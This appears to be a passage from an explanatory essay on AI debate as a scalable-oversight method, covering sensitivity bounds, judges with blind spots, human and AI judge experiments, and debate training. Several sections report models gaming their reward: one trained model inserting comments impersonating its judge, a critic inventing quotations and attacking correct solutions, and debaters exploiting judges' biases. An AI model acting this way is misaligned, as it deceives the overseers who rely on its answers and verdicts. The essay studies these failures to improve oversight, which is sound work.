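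Bob needs to understand only the structure of the argument, not which papers are wrong, so Alice gains nothing by hiding an error where neither of them can find it. If the argument is fragile enough for one hidden error to matter, Bob objects to its fragility and wins.

The robust calculations that Chen and colleagues check with a single prover are a special case. If a result still holds when any 5% of the answers are wrong, its sensitivity is at most 20. This protocol lets Alice work out her sub-claims as the debate proceeds, which their method does not.

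### Three levels and 970,299 end points

Now suppose that whether each of the 99 papers qualifies depends on 99 further points, and each of those depends on 99 more. The full argument has 99 × 99 × 99, or 970,299, end points. The parties set the limit on sensitivity at 4.

If Alice's first answer is false, correcting all her mistakes at the first level would reverse the conclusion. Those mistakes therefore have a total weight of at least 1, out of a total of at most 4, and Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking one of them. Alice then has to defend a false sub-claim, and the same reasoning applies at the next level. After d levels, the chance that she is defending something false in front of the judge is at least

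1 / ρ^d,

which is 1/64 for a sensitivity of 4 and three levels.

The parties can run the debate many times and require Alice to win every run. An honest Alice with correct answers always wins, so the repetition doesn't reduce her chance of success. A false claim passes all 190 runs about 5% of the time. If each final question takes the judge half an hour, 190 runs take 95 hours, while judging all the end points would take 55 years without a break. But an honest Alice has to give correct answers to 297 sub-claims in each run, so she must know how to support her claim at every level.

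Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better without knowing more about how the judge thinks. Suppose an argument has d levels and every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ. However a checker picks m end points to ask about, some set of errors reverses the conclusion and has at most an m/ρ^d chance of being hit. With a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, a checker must ask at least 61 questions to accept the true claim every time and catch the false one 95% of the time, counting both the judge's questions and those Bob has to settle for himself. The bound assumes that the end points are all different questions and treats human judgment as an oracle.

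### Chains and redundant support

Policy arguments differ widely in sensitivity. Suppose a city claims that charging drivers to enter the centre will reduce asthma in children. One argument for this has ten steps, including that the charge deters drivers, that they don't switch to side streets, and that pollution falls near schools. If every step is necessary, an error in any one of them breaks the argument, so its sensitivity is 10. Splitting the chain into two halves of five steps doesn't lower the sensitivity, because the argument depends on both halves and each half depends on five steps, which gives 2 × 5 = 10.

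Another argument is that asthma fell in all ten cities that have introduced such a charge. Everyone agrees that three would be enough to support the claim, so the claim fails only if the city is wrong about at least eight of the ten. The sensitivity is therefore 1.25, and if the claim fails, checking one randomly chosen city has at least an 80% chance of finding an error.

The difference grows with the number of levels. The table compares arguments with three levels and ten sub-claims at each step, which gives 1,000 end points. In each argument, Alice says that every sub-claim is true.

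| Rule at every step | Sensitivity of each step | Smallest chance that one run exposes a false claim | Runs for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten must be true | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| At least six must be true | 2 | 1 in 8 | 23 |
| At least three must be true | 1.25 | 51% | 5 |

With the first rule, the judge would do better to ignore the debate and check all 1,000 end points. This is a problem for safety claims such as "The dam will hold in every flood", which is a conjunction with one part for each kind of flood, so a single exception makes it false. Such a claim is easy to check only if it has few parts or somebody finds a more robust argument for it.

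A debater who loses because an argument is too sensitive may still be right. Every step of a mathematical proof is necessary, so a long proof would fail this test, even though a proof checker such as Lean could confirm it in seconds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical sub-claims and use debate for the rest. Many policy arguments can't be checked by machine. The forecasters who distrusted long theoretical arguments about the risk from AI would probably welcome a rule against overly sensitive arguments, but breaking that rule doesn't show that an argument's conclusion is false.

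### Who chooses the combining rule?

All these numbers depend on the rule that turns sub-claims into a conclusion. Li and colleagues assume a simple rule that everyone accepts at the start, and require that people can easily verify that the sub-claims settle the question. The parties to a policy dispute may have no such rule.

The results from the 73 teams that studied immigration and support for social policies show how much the choice can matter. Of their 89 conclusions, 54 rejected the hypothesis that immigration reduces support and 23 supported it. Two sides could agree about all 89 conclusions and still disagree about what follows from them. Suppose one side proposes that a majority of conclusions should decide. The hypothesis then fails, and the argument against it has a sensitivity of 5.4, since at least 10 of the 54 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. Suppose the other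 side proposes that a hypothesis should remain open as long as a quarter of the conclusions support it. The 23 are just enough to keep it open, although Bob might object to the sensitivity of 23.

The debaters could hold a separate debate about which combining rule is better, but that debate would need a combining rule too. Barnes and Christiano met a related difficulty when dishonest debaters made a series of true claims with a misleading overall implication. They added a question to each round about which answer the claims supported when taken together. This lets the honest debater object, but it also leaves the judge to make some of the broad judgments that the debate was supposed to break down.

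### Papers that are wrong together

Sixty-six papers aren't redundant support if they all use the same faulty survey. The protocol's guarantee still holds in that case, because it covers every possible combination of errors. An earlier version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, and its main theorem was wrong. The corrected definition limits how often each individual sub-claim is wrong but allows the errors to occur together in any way.

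If all 66 papers are wrong, Bob is certain to pick a wrong one, but the judge still has to recognise the error. When papers disagree, Bob has a clue about which one to pick, and the judge can compare them. A flaw that all the papers share is harder to notice, especially if the judge learned the subject from them.

The rule can also give the wrong answer when every entry is correct. Suppose a drug does nothing, but one trial in twenty shows a benefit by chance. Researchers run 1,320 careful trials, of which 66 show a benefit. Journals publish all 66 but only 33 of the other 1,254. Alice can truthfully say that 66 of the 99 published trials are sound and support the drug. Bob won't catch her in a lie however often they repeat the debate, because the error is in treating the published trials as a fair sample of all the trials.

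Even when the verdict is right, a debater can choose which true statements the judge hears. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a debater that wants to convey something besides the answer. In the protocol from the caffeine example, the debater can shift each estimate slightly without losing, and the amount of information it conveys this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In a dispute about a drug, a debater might win honestly while choosing examples that make a rival company look careless.

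### A judge with a blind spot

So far we have assumed that the judge never makes a mistake. If the judge has a random 1% chance of misjudging each final question, an honest Alice survives 190 runs only 15% of the time. The parties can reduce this risk by asking three people each question and taking the majority answer. If their errors are independent, the error rate falls to 0.03%, and Alice survives about 94% of the time.

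Asking more people doesn't help when they all tend to make the same mistake. Alice also chooses the sub-claims, so she may be able to lead the debate towards questions that people reliably get wrong. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* leaves open what a debate can verify if the judge answers some set of questions incorrectly.

Mistakes of this kind can also affect what AI systems learn. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters that start without knowing how the judge decides and learn only from the verdicts. For any whole number d above 1, they construct a problem that the debaters can learn with d mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge is wrong in k rounds, the number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to d × k. A learner that is shown the answer after each guess does much better, because k wrong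 answers add little more than k mistakes in the long run. These are worst cases, and nobody knows how often real questions resemble them.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a way to make debates tolerate a judge with blind spots. Irving assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob may therefore replace the judge's answers with any he likes on up to that share of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive any such set of errors.

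Bob must decide in advance which answers to overrule, or he could overrule whichever one was about to defeat him. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Anyone can ask Cliff whether he would reject the judge's answer to a given question, and he returns to his saved state after each reply. The parties ask Cliff about a random sample of questions to check that he doesn't reject too many of the judge's answers. Cliff may need to have thought through a great deal in advance, and Irving doesn't yet know how to avoid that.

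He also points out that the share of wrong answers depends on which questions people count. Suppose people ordinarily face a million questions and the judge is wrong about 10,000 of them, an error rate of 1%. Because training rewards debaters for winning, their debates might come to end nearly always on one of those 10,000 questions. A judge who is right 99% of the time in ordinary life would then be wrong in nearly every debate. The parties can observe which questions debates reach and could measure the error rate on those instead, but they would still have to assume that the judge is usually right about them.

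Wei Dai, commenting on the post, asked how anyone could choose ε, since many of the questions people would want to put to the judge have no known right answers to compare with the judge's. He also doubted that many arguments could survive Bob's objections. He imagined a debate about one particular computer program, with the judge replaced by an oracle that always knows whether a program halts. Questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob can overrule the oracle on every one of them and stay within his allowance. Alice then can't win unless she can prove the answer without the oracle.

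The same thing could happen with policy. Questions about one city's congestion charge are a tiny fraction of all the questions people answer, so Bob could overrule the judge on all of them. Measuring his allowance only on questions about congestion charges would prevent this, but the parties would then have to know how often the judge is wrong on those questions.

Irving replied that there are roughly two ways to choose ε. On some questions, people can get more accurate answers by putting in more effort, for example by giving a team of experts more time, and can then use those answers to measure how often the ordinary judge was wrong. This works best where extra effort brings people closer to the truth. The 73 teams of social scientists worked hard and still disagreed, so their answers could not have served as a standard for checking anyone else's.

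The other way is to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it a little. Irving admits that this "isn't amazing", though he expects developers to set many safety limits this way. It finds the largest error allowance at which the system is still useful, but the judge's real error rate could be higher, and the procedure would not reveal this.

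## Do debates between AI systems help people judge controversial claims?

The theorems about debate depend on how often the judge is wrong, which nobody can establish by proof. Researchers have therefore shown real judges debates between AI systems, usually about questions with a recorded answer, and counted how many the judges got right.

These experiments usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. A judge who always believes the adviser will therefore be right half the time. Debate can do better than consultancy just by misleading judges less, so it also matters whether judges are more accurate after a debate than before it.

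Some early successes for debate came on a narrower task than judging a controversial claim. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters had read a science-fiction story that the judge could not see. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the text, which suggests that the debaters helped partly by supplying evidence. In public controversies, people can often find the evidence but have more trouble weighing it.

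### People with opinions about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people in the United States to judge claims such as that homemade cloth masks block viral particles less well than surgical masks. Half of the judges had mainstream views on COVID-19 and half had sceptical ones. Each judge first said whether a claim was true and how sure they were. They then followed three rounds of argument between two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and could question both before giving a final verdict. The researchers ran 448 of these debates and 448 other sessions in which a single copy argued for an assigned answer.

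| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser | Debate's lead in final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

Debate's lead over the single adviser is statistically significant overall and among mainstream judges, but not among sceptics (p = 0.2). The difference between the two groups' leads is not significant either (p = 0.13), so the study doesn't show that debate suits one group better. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups, which differed mainly in how they responded to the single adviser.

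In the single-adviser sessions, judges ended up 84% accurate when the adviser was right and 37% accurate when it was wrong. Of those who started with the right answer and heard an adviser argue against it, about half switched to the wrong one.

These results are encouraging, but the two groups did not disagree much about the claims. Sceptics were almost as accurate as mainstream judges at the start, presumably because a person can distrust official advice on COVID-19 and still know which mask works better. The experiment therefore shows that debate can help sceptics, but it is weaker evidence that debate can correct the beliefs behind their scepticism. The AI systems could also cite scientific sources, and the study did not test whether people would have done as well by reading those sources themselves.

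A judge who is right 70% of the time provides only modest evidence. Suppose someone thinks a claim has a 20% chance of being true, then learns that one of these judges called it true after a debate. If the judge is equally accurate on true and false claims, the probability rises to 37%. The same judge's opinion before the debate would have raised it to 30%. The judges' confidence was not a very reliable indicator of whether they were right. Their average *Brier score*, which measures the squared error of stated probabilities, was 0.231 after debate, compared with 0.25 for always answering "50%". With a single adviser it was 0.335, worse than always answering "50%".

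### Mistaken beliefs about unfamiliar topics

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) tested more directly whether debate can overcome a mistaken belief. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, and wrote pairs of statements in which a false general belief would make a false detail sound plausible. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is likely to misjudge a question about how the United States regulated them in the 1970s. The debaters were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and 507 people took part in five experiments. In each experiment, about half of the judges started with the correct general belief and half with the mistaken one.

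| What the judges did | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | No |
| Read a debate, with a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | Yes |
| Read a debate, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |

Debate raised these judges' accuracy by 16 points, more than twice the gain in the COVID-19 study, but they started below 50%. If the debate had left them all guessing, their accuracy would still have risen to 50%, so only the last 7.6 points suggest that they found the truth rather than just doubting a false belief. The percentages are consistent with 53 of 92 people judging correctly after the debate, and 92 coin tosses would give at least 53 heads about 9% of the time. The study is therefore good evidence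 that debate can make people doubt a false belief, but weaker evidence that it leads them to the true one.

The voting results come from combining individual verdicts afterwards, and they suggest an easy way to improve accuracy. Discussion did not improve accuracy in a separate experiment, in which small groups of judges read a debate and then discussed it for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. Confidence was a better guide to whether a verdict was right here than in the COVID-19 study. Across the debate and discussion experiments, 61% of all verdicts after debate were right, compared with 74% of those from judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100.

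### AI judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so AI developers would like weaker AI systems to do the judging. Rahman and colleagues got encouraging results when they gave GPT-4o the backgrounds and beliefs of their human participants. It judged 78.5% of the debates correctly, compared with 70.1% for the humans and 69.8% for GPT-4o without this information.

Carro and colleagues found a less consistent pattern. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that change was not quite statistically significant, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew most of the answers already, so they had little to learn from the debates. The researchers suggest that debate works better when it supplies information the judge lacks than when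 the judge has to give up an existing belief.

They also tested panels of AI judges, some told to start from a true general belief and some from a false one. In panels of three copies of the same model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer during discussion 26% of the time, but a wrong answer only 18% of the time. Requiring the panel to agree reduced accuracy from 49% to 44%. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven judges with different models and personas, but the design doesn't separate the effect of the models from that of the personas.

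These findings are relevant to a concern called *judge hacking*, in which debaters learn to exploit a judge's systematic mistakes. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and co-authors (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that such mistakes could let dishonest debaters win, and that juries might help if their members have different biases. Seven copies of one model make a poor jury by that standard, and large panels of copies were no more accurate than small ones.

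### Style and speaking order

The debaters in those experiments had no special training in how to exploit judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, gave one side an unfair style on purpose. They used four short detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI system accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, and both had to stick to the facts of the story. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches in one of four ways:

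- *Anchoring*: the argument repeats and builds on a first impression.
- *Jargon*: the argument uses technical or legal language that adds nothing.
- *Fallacies*: the argument contains faulty logic, such as a false choice between two options.
- *Verbosity*: the argument is longer.

They preregistered their main hypothesis and analysis, and 369 people each judged one debate. Taken together, the rewrites shifted verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = .002). This shift is relative to a neutral debate, so moving the same tricks from one side to the other would change the vote by about 17 points. The rewrites helped the side that used them whether it was accusing the culprit or the innocent suspect.

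No single trick had a significant effect. The estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but the longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so length may not explain the full 11.1 points. The researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it had swayed at least one of six AI judges and had swayed none in the wrong direction. The 8.6-point effect therefore comes from tricks that had already worked on an AI judge. This is a fair model of a debater that has practised on AI judges, but it probably overstates the effect of ordinary bad style.

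Judges were also right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% of the time when it spoke second. However, the speaking order was fixed within each story. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the gap may be partly because the mysteries where it spoke first were easier.

Only about 30% of the people who read a manipulated debate correctly identified which side had the unfair style. Those who did were less likely to vote for that side. Among participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Careful readers may have been better both at noticing these features and at reaching the right verdict, so the results don't establish that giving judges a checklist would help.

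Debate is supposed to work because lying is harder than refuting a lie, but a debater who uses jargon or a long speech may not be telling a specific lie for the opponent to refute. The opponent can object to the style, but the judge still has to recognise the problem.

### When people know that the AI is usually right

In most debate experiments, the judge doesn't know which answer the AI system would give if asked directly. People who use AI systems at work usually know that answer, and they know that the system is right more often than they are. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied how this knowledge affects people's judgment in *Confirmation Bias*.

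In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and co-authors, people who talked with a language model answered questions better than either the people or the model alone. But on the questions of factual knowledge, people who talked with the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right. This weakens the evidence that people can question a model and notice its mistakes. A simpler strategy might explain much of the success, in which people answered if they knew and otherwise accepted what the model said.

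Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and a model is right about 75% of all questions and equally often about those the person doesn't know. If the person answers the questions they know and accepts the model's answers to the rest, they get 30% + 70% × 75%, or 82.5%, without ever catching the model in an error. Once the model can answer every question the person can, the same strategy only matches the model's accuracy. Success with an older model could therefore disappear as models improve.

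In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Each person answered four questions, and the model's initial answer was right for three of them. People answered 55% of questions correctly at first, little better than chance, and 71% after talking with the model. They would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's initial answer.

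Half of the participants had also read the model's arguments for both possible answers, much like a one-round debate. This had no significant overall benefit, but these participants did better on the questions where the model was wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. If the result holds up, it would be useful, because a judge can improve on a model's answers only by noticing when they are wrong.

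A second experiment gave 106 people about 20 minutes of online research for each of 48 questions. One group also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up. Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without, close to the model's own 75%. After their research, people were more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues point out that they tested only simple methods and that their results are weak evidence about more elaborate ones. Still, the participants had the internet and a definite question, which is more than most people have when they judge a politician's claim.

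### Cooperation instead of debate

Some of these problems come from asking AI systems to win. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked two AI advisers to work out together why they disagreed. Each adviser reads the other's argument, identifies the point causing the disagreement, and then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. After at most five turns, a weaker AI judge reads the exchange and decides.

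On 620 expert-level questions that exactly one of two advisers initially got right, judges were right 62.1% of the time after the advisers cooperated and 49.2% after they debated. Cooperation did better in 10 of 12 combinations of advisers, judges and question sets. The weakest judges gained the most from cooperation, while stronger ones did slightly better with debate.

Other figures in the same study make cooperation look less impressive. Judges who read separate arguments from the two advisers, with no exchange between them, were right 57.0% of the time, more often than with debate. Always believing the better adviser of each pair would have given 64.6% accuracy, more than cooperation did. One judge accepted the advisers' shared answer in 605 of the 607 cases where they reached one, so in practice the advisers were deciding the answer.

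A judge can safely accept almost any agreement between advisers who are honest and competent, which Jiang and colleagues assume their advisers are. They acknowledge the danger of an "agreement trap", in which both advisers settle on the wrong answer. The judge has no protection if the two systems share a mistake or are deceptive. People may also be harder to bring to agreement than AI systems. In the eight-week collaboration on AI risk, the two groups hardly changed their views.

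### Debate as a training method

AI developers are also interested in using debate to train AI systems. In *reinforcement learning*, a system produces many answers, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. If an AI judge sets the reward, the system may learn to give answers that the judge scores highly instead of getting better at the task, a problem called *reward hacking*. A debate could help by giving the judge a critic that points out flaws in the answers.

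Elasky and colleagues first tested whether a critic makes the judge's labels more accurate, without training any model on those labels. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Judges were scored on how well they recognised right and wrong solutions, with equal weight given to each. In three of five pairings of models, they scored 7 to 16 points higher with a critic than when they heard only the proposer defend its solution. The critic brought no benefit in the other two pairings.

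Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. In one pairing where debate didn't help, the judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts reviewed without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. A critic's objection is like a certificate that a solution has a flaw, and it is of little use to a judge who accepts it without checking. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, as Elasky and colleagues say, but anyone planning a debate could check both conditions beforehand. Later rounds made almost no difference, so one good objection may be enough.

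Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) then used debate to train a model in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). A Google model solved mathematics problems as Alice and criticised the solutions as Bob. A weaker Google model voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share.

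Without Bob, the model quickly learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell from a peak of 72.6%. With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

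The critic, Bob, also needed restrictions. In early trials without a length limit, he wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but also kept him from fully explaining subtle errors. Under one version of the instructions, Bob was supposed to confirm correct solutions, but he learned to attack them anyway because only attacks earned him a reward. Against an even weaker judge, he made up quotations from Alice's work. Kenton and colleagues think that current debate training will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

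These judges were AI systems. In the experiments with human judges described above, the debaters followed instructions but had not been trained to persuade them. A debater trained with thousands of human judges might find more effective tricks than the four in the detective stories.

### Why researchers choose questions with known answers

In nearly all of these experiments, the correct answer was already known from journal articles, the solution to a mystery story, an exam key or software tests. The researchers needed it to tell whether judges who changed their minds had learned something or been misled. Kenton and colleagues kept the correct answers out of their debate training and used them only to measure the results. Without those answers, the rising rewards of the model that was impersonating its judge would have looked like progress.

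Rahman and colleagues wanted claims on which people held strong and opposing beliefs and which experts had also checked against published research, but few collections had both. They then removed claims that reliable sources could not verify or that depended heavily on the date. The remaining claims were controversial among the public, but much less so among scientists. A person who distrusts the journals could therefore accept every number in the study and conclude only that debate had moved people 7 points closer to agreeing with the journals.

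Because the judges didn't see the answers, the results have some bearing on questions that experts have settled but outsiders can't easily check, such as whether a well-studied drug works. They apply less well to questions that experts still dispute. Experts settle a question when the evidence is strong enough to convince them, and the honest debater in an experiment can cite that evidence. On an open question, an honest debater has less evidence to cite and may not know which side is right. The 70% accuracy on settled claims about COVID-19 is therefore probably too high an estimate for a debate about where the virus came from, which was the subject of the Rootclaim contest.

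### Questions with no accepted answer

An earlier study by Carro, Mester and co-authors, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), is an exception because it used subjective questions. The researchers first measured which position each AI model favoured. They then told the model about a judge whose views conflicted with its own, and let it choose which side to defend. Because these questions had no correct answers, the researchers measured which side persuaded the judge and how good the arguments seemed.

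The models tended to choose the side the judge would like over the one they had favoured. They were more persuasive when they defended their own position, but their arguments for the opposite position were rated better in direct comparisons. When debaters took turns, the second speaker had a significant advantage.

If a debater argues more persuasively for what it believes, that may help on factual questions, since a capable model's beliefs are often true. But on a question such as whether midday deliveries matter more than midday buses, the same tendency could favour the model's own opinion. Using two copies of one model would not remove this bias, because both would lean the same way. The city might then adopt the model's preference while believing the debate was fair.

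Experiments with known answers can't measure a judge's accuracy on questions without an objective answer, because accuracy has no agreed meaning there. But the failures these experiments have revealed are more likely to carry over. If jargon can change a verdict about a fictional theft, it can probably change one about bus lanes, where no fact can prove the verdict wrong. Kenton and colleagues likewise warn that an AI judge may find plausible but unsound arguments much harder to recognise on such questions.

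Some of these weaknesses can be tested without knowing the right answer. A city could rerun the same debate with the speaking order reversed, with both cases rewritten in plain language, or with debaters built on different models, and show each version to a new panel selected in the same way. If the verdict changes by more than chance would explain, it depends on something other than the merits of the plans. A stable verdict would rule out a few sources of error, though every panel could still share the same prejudice.
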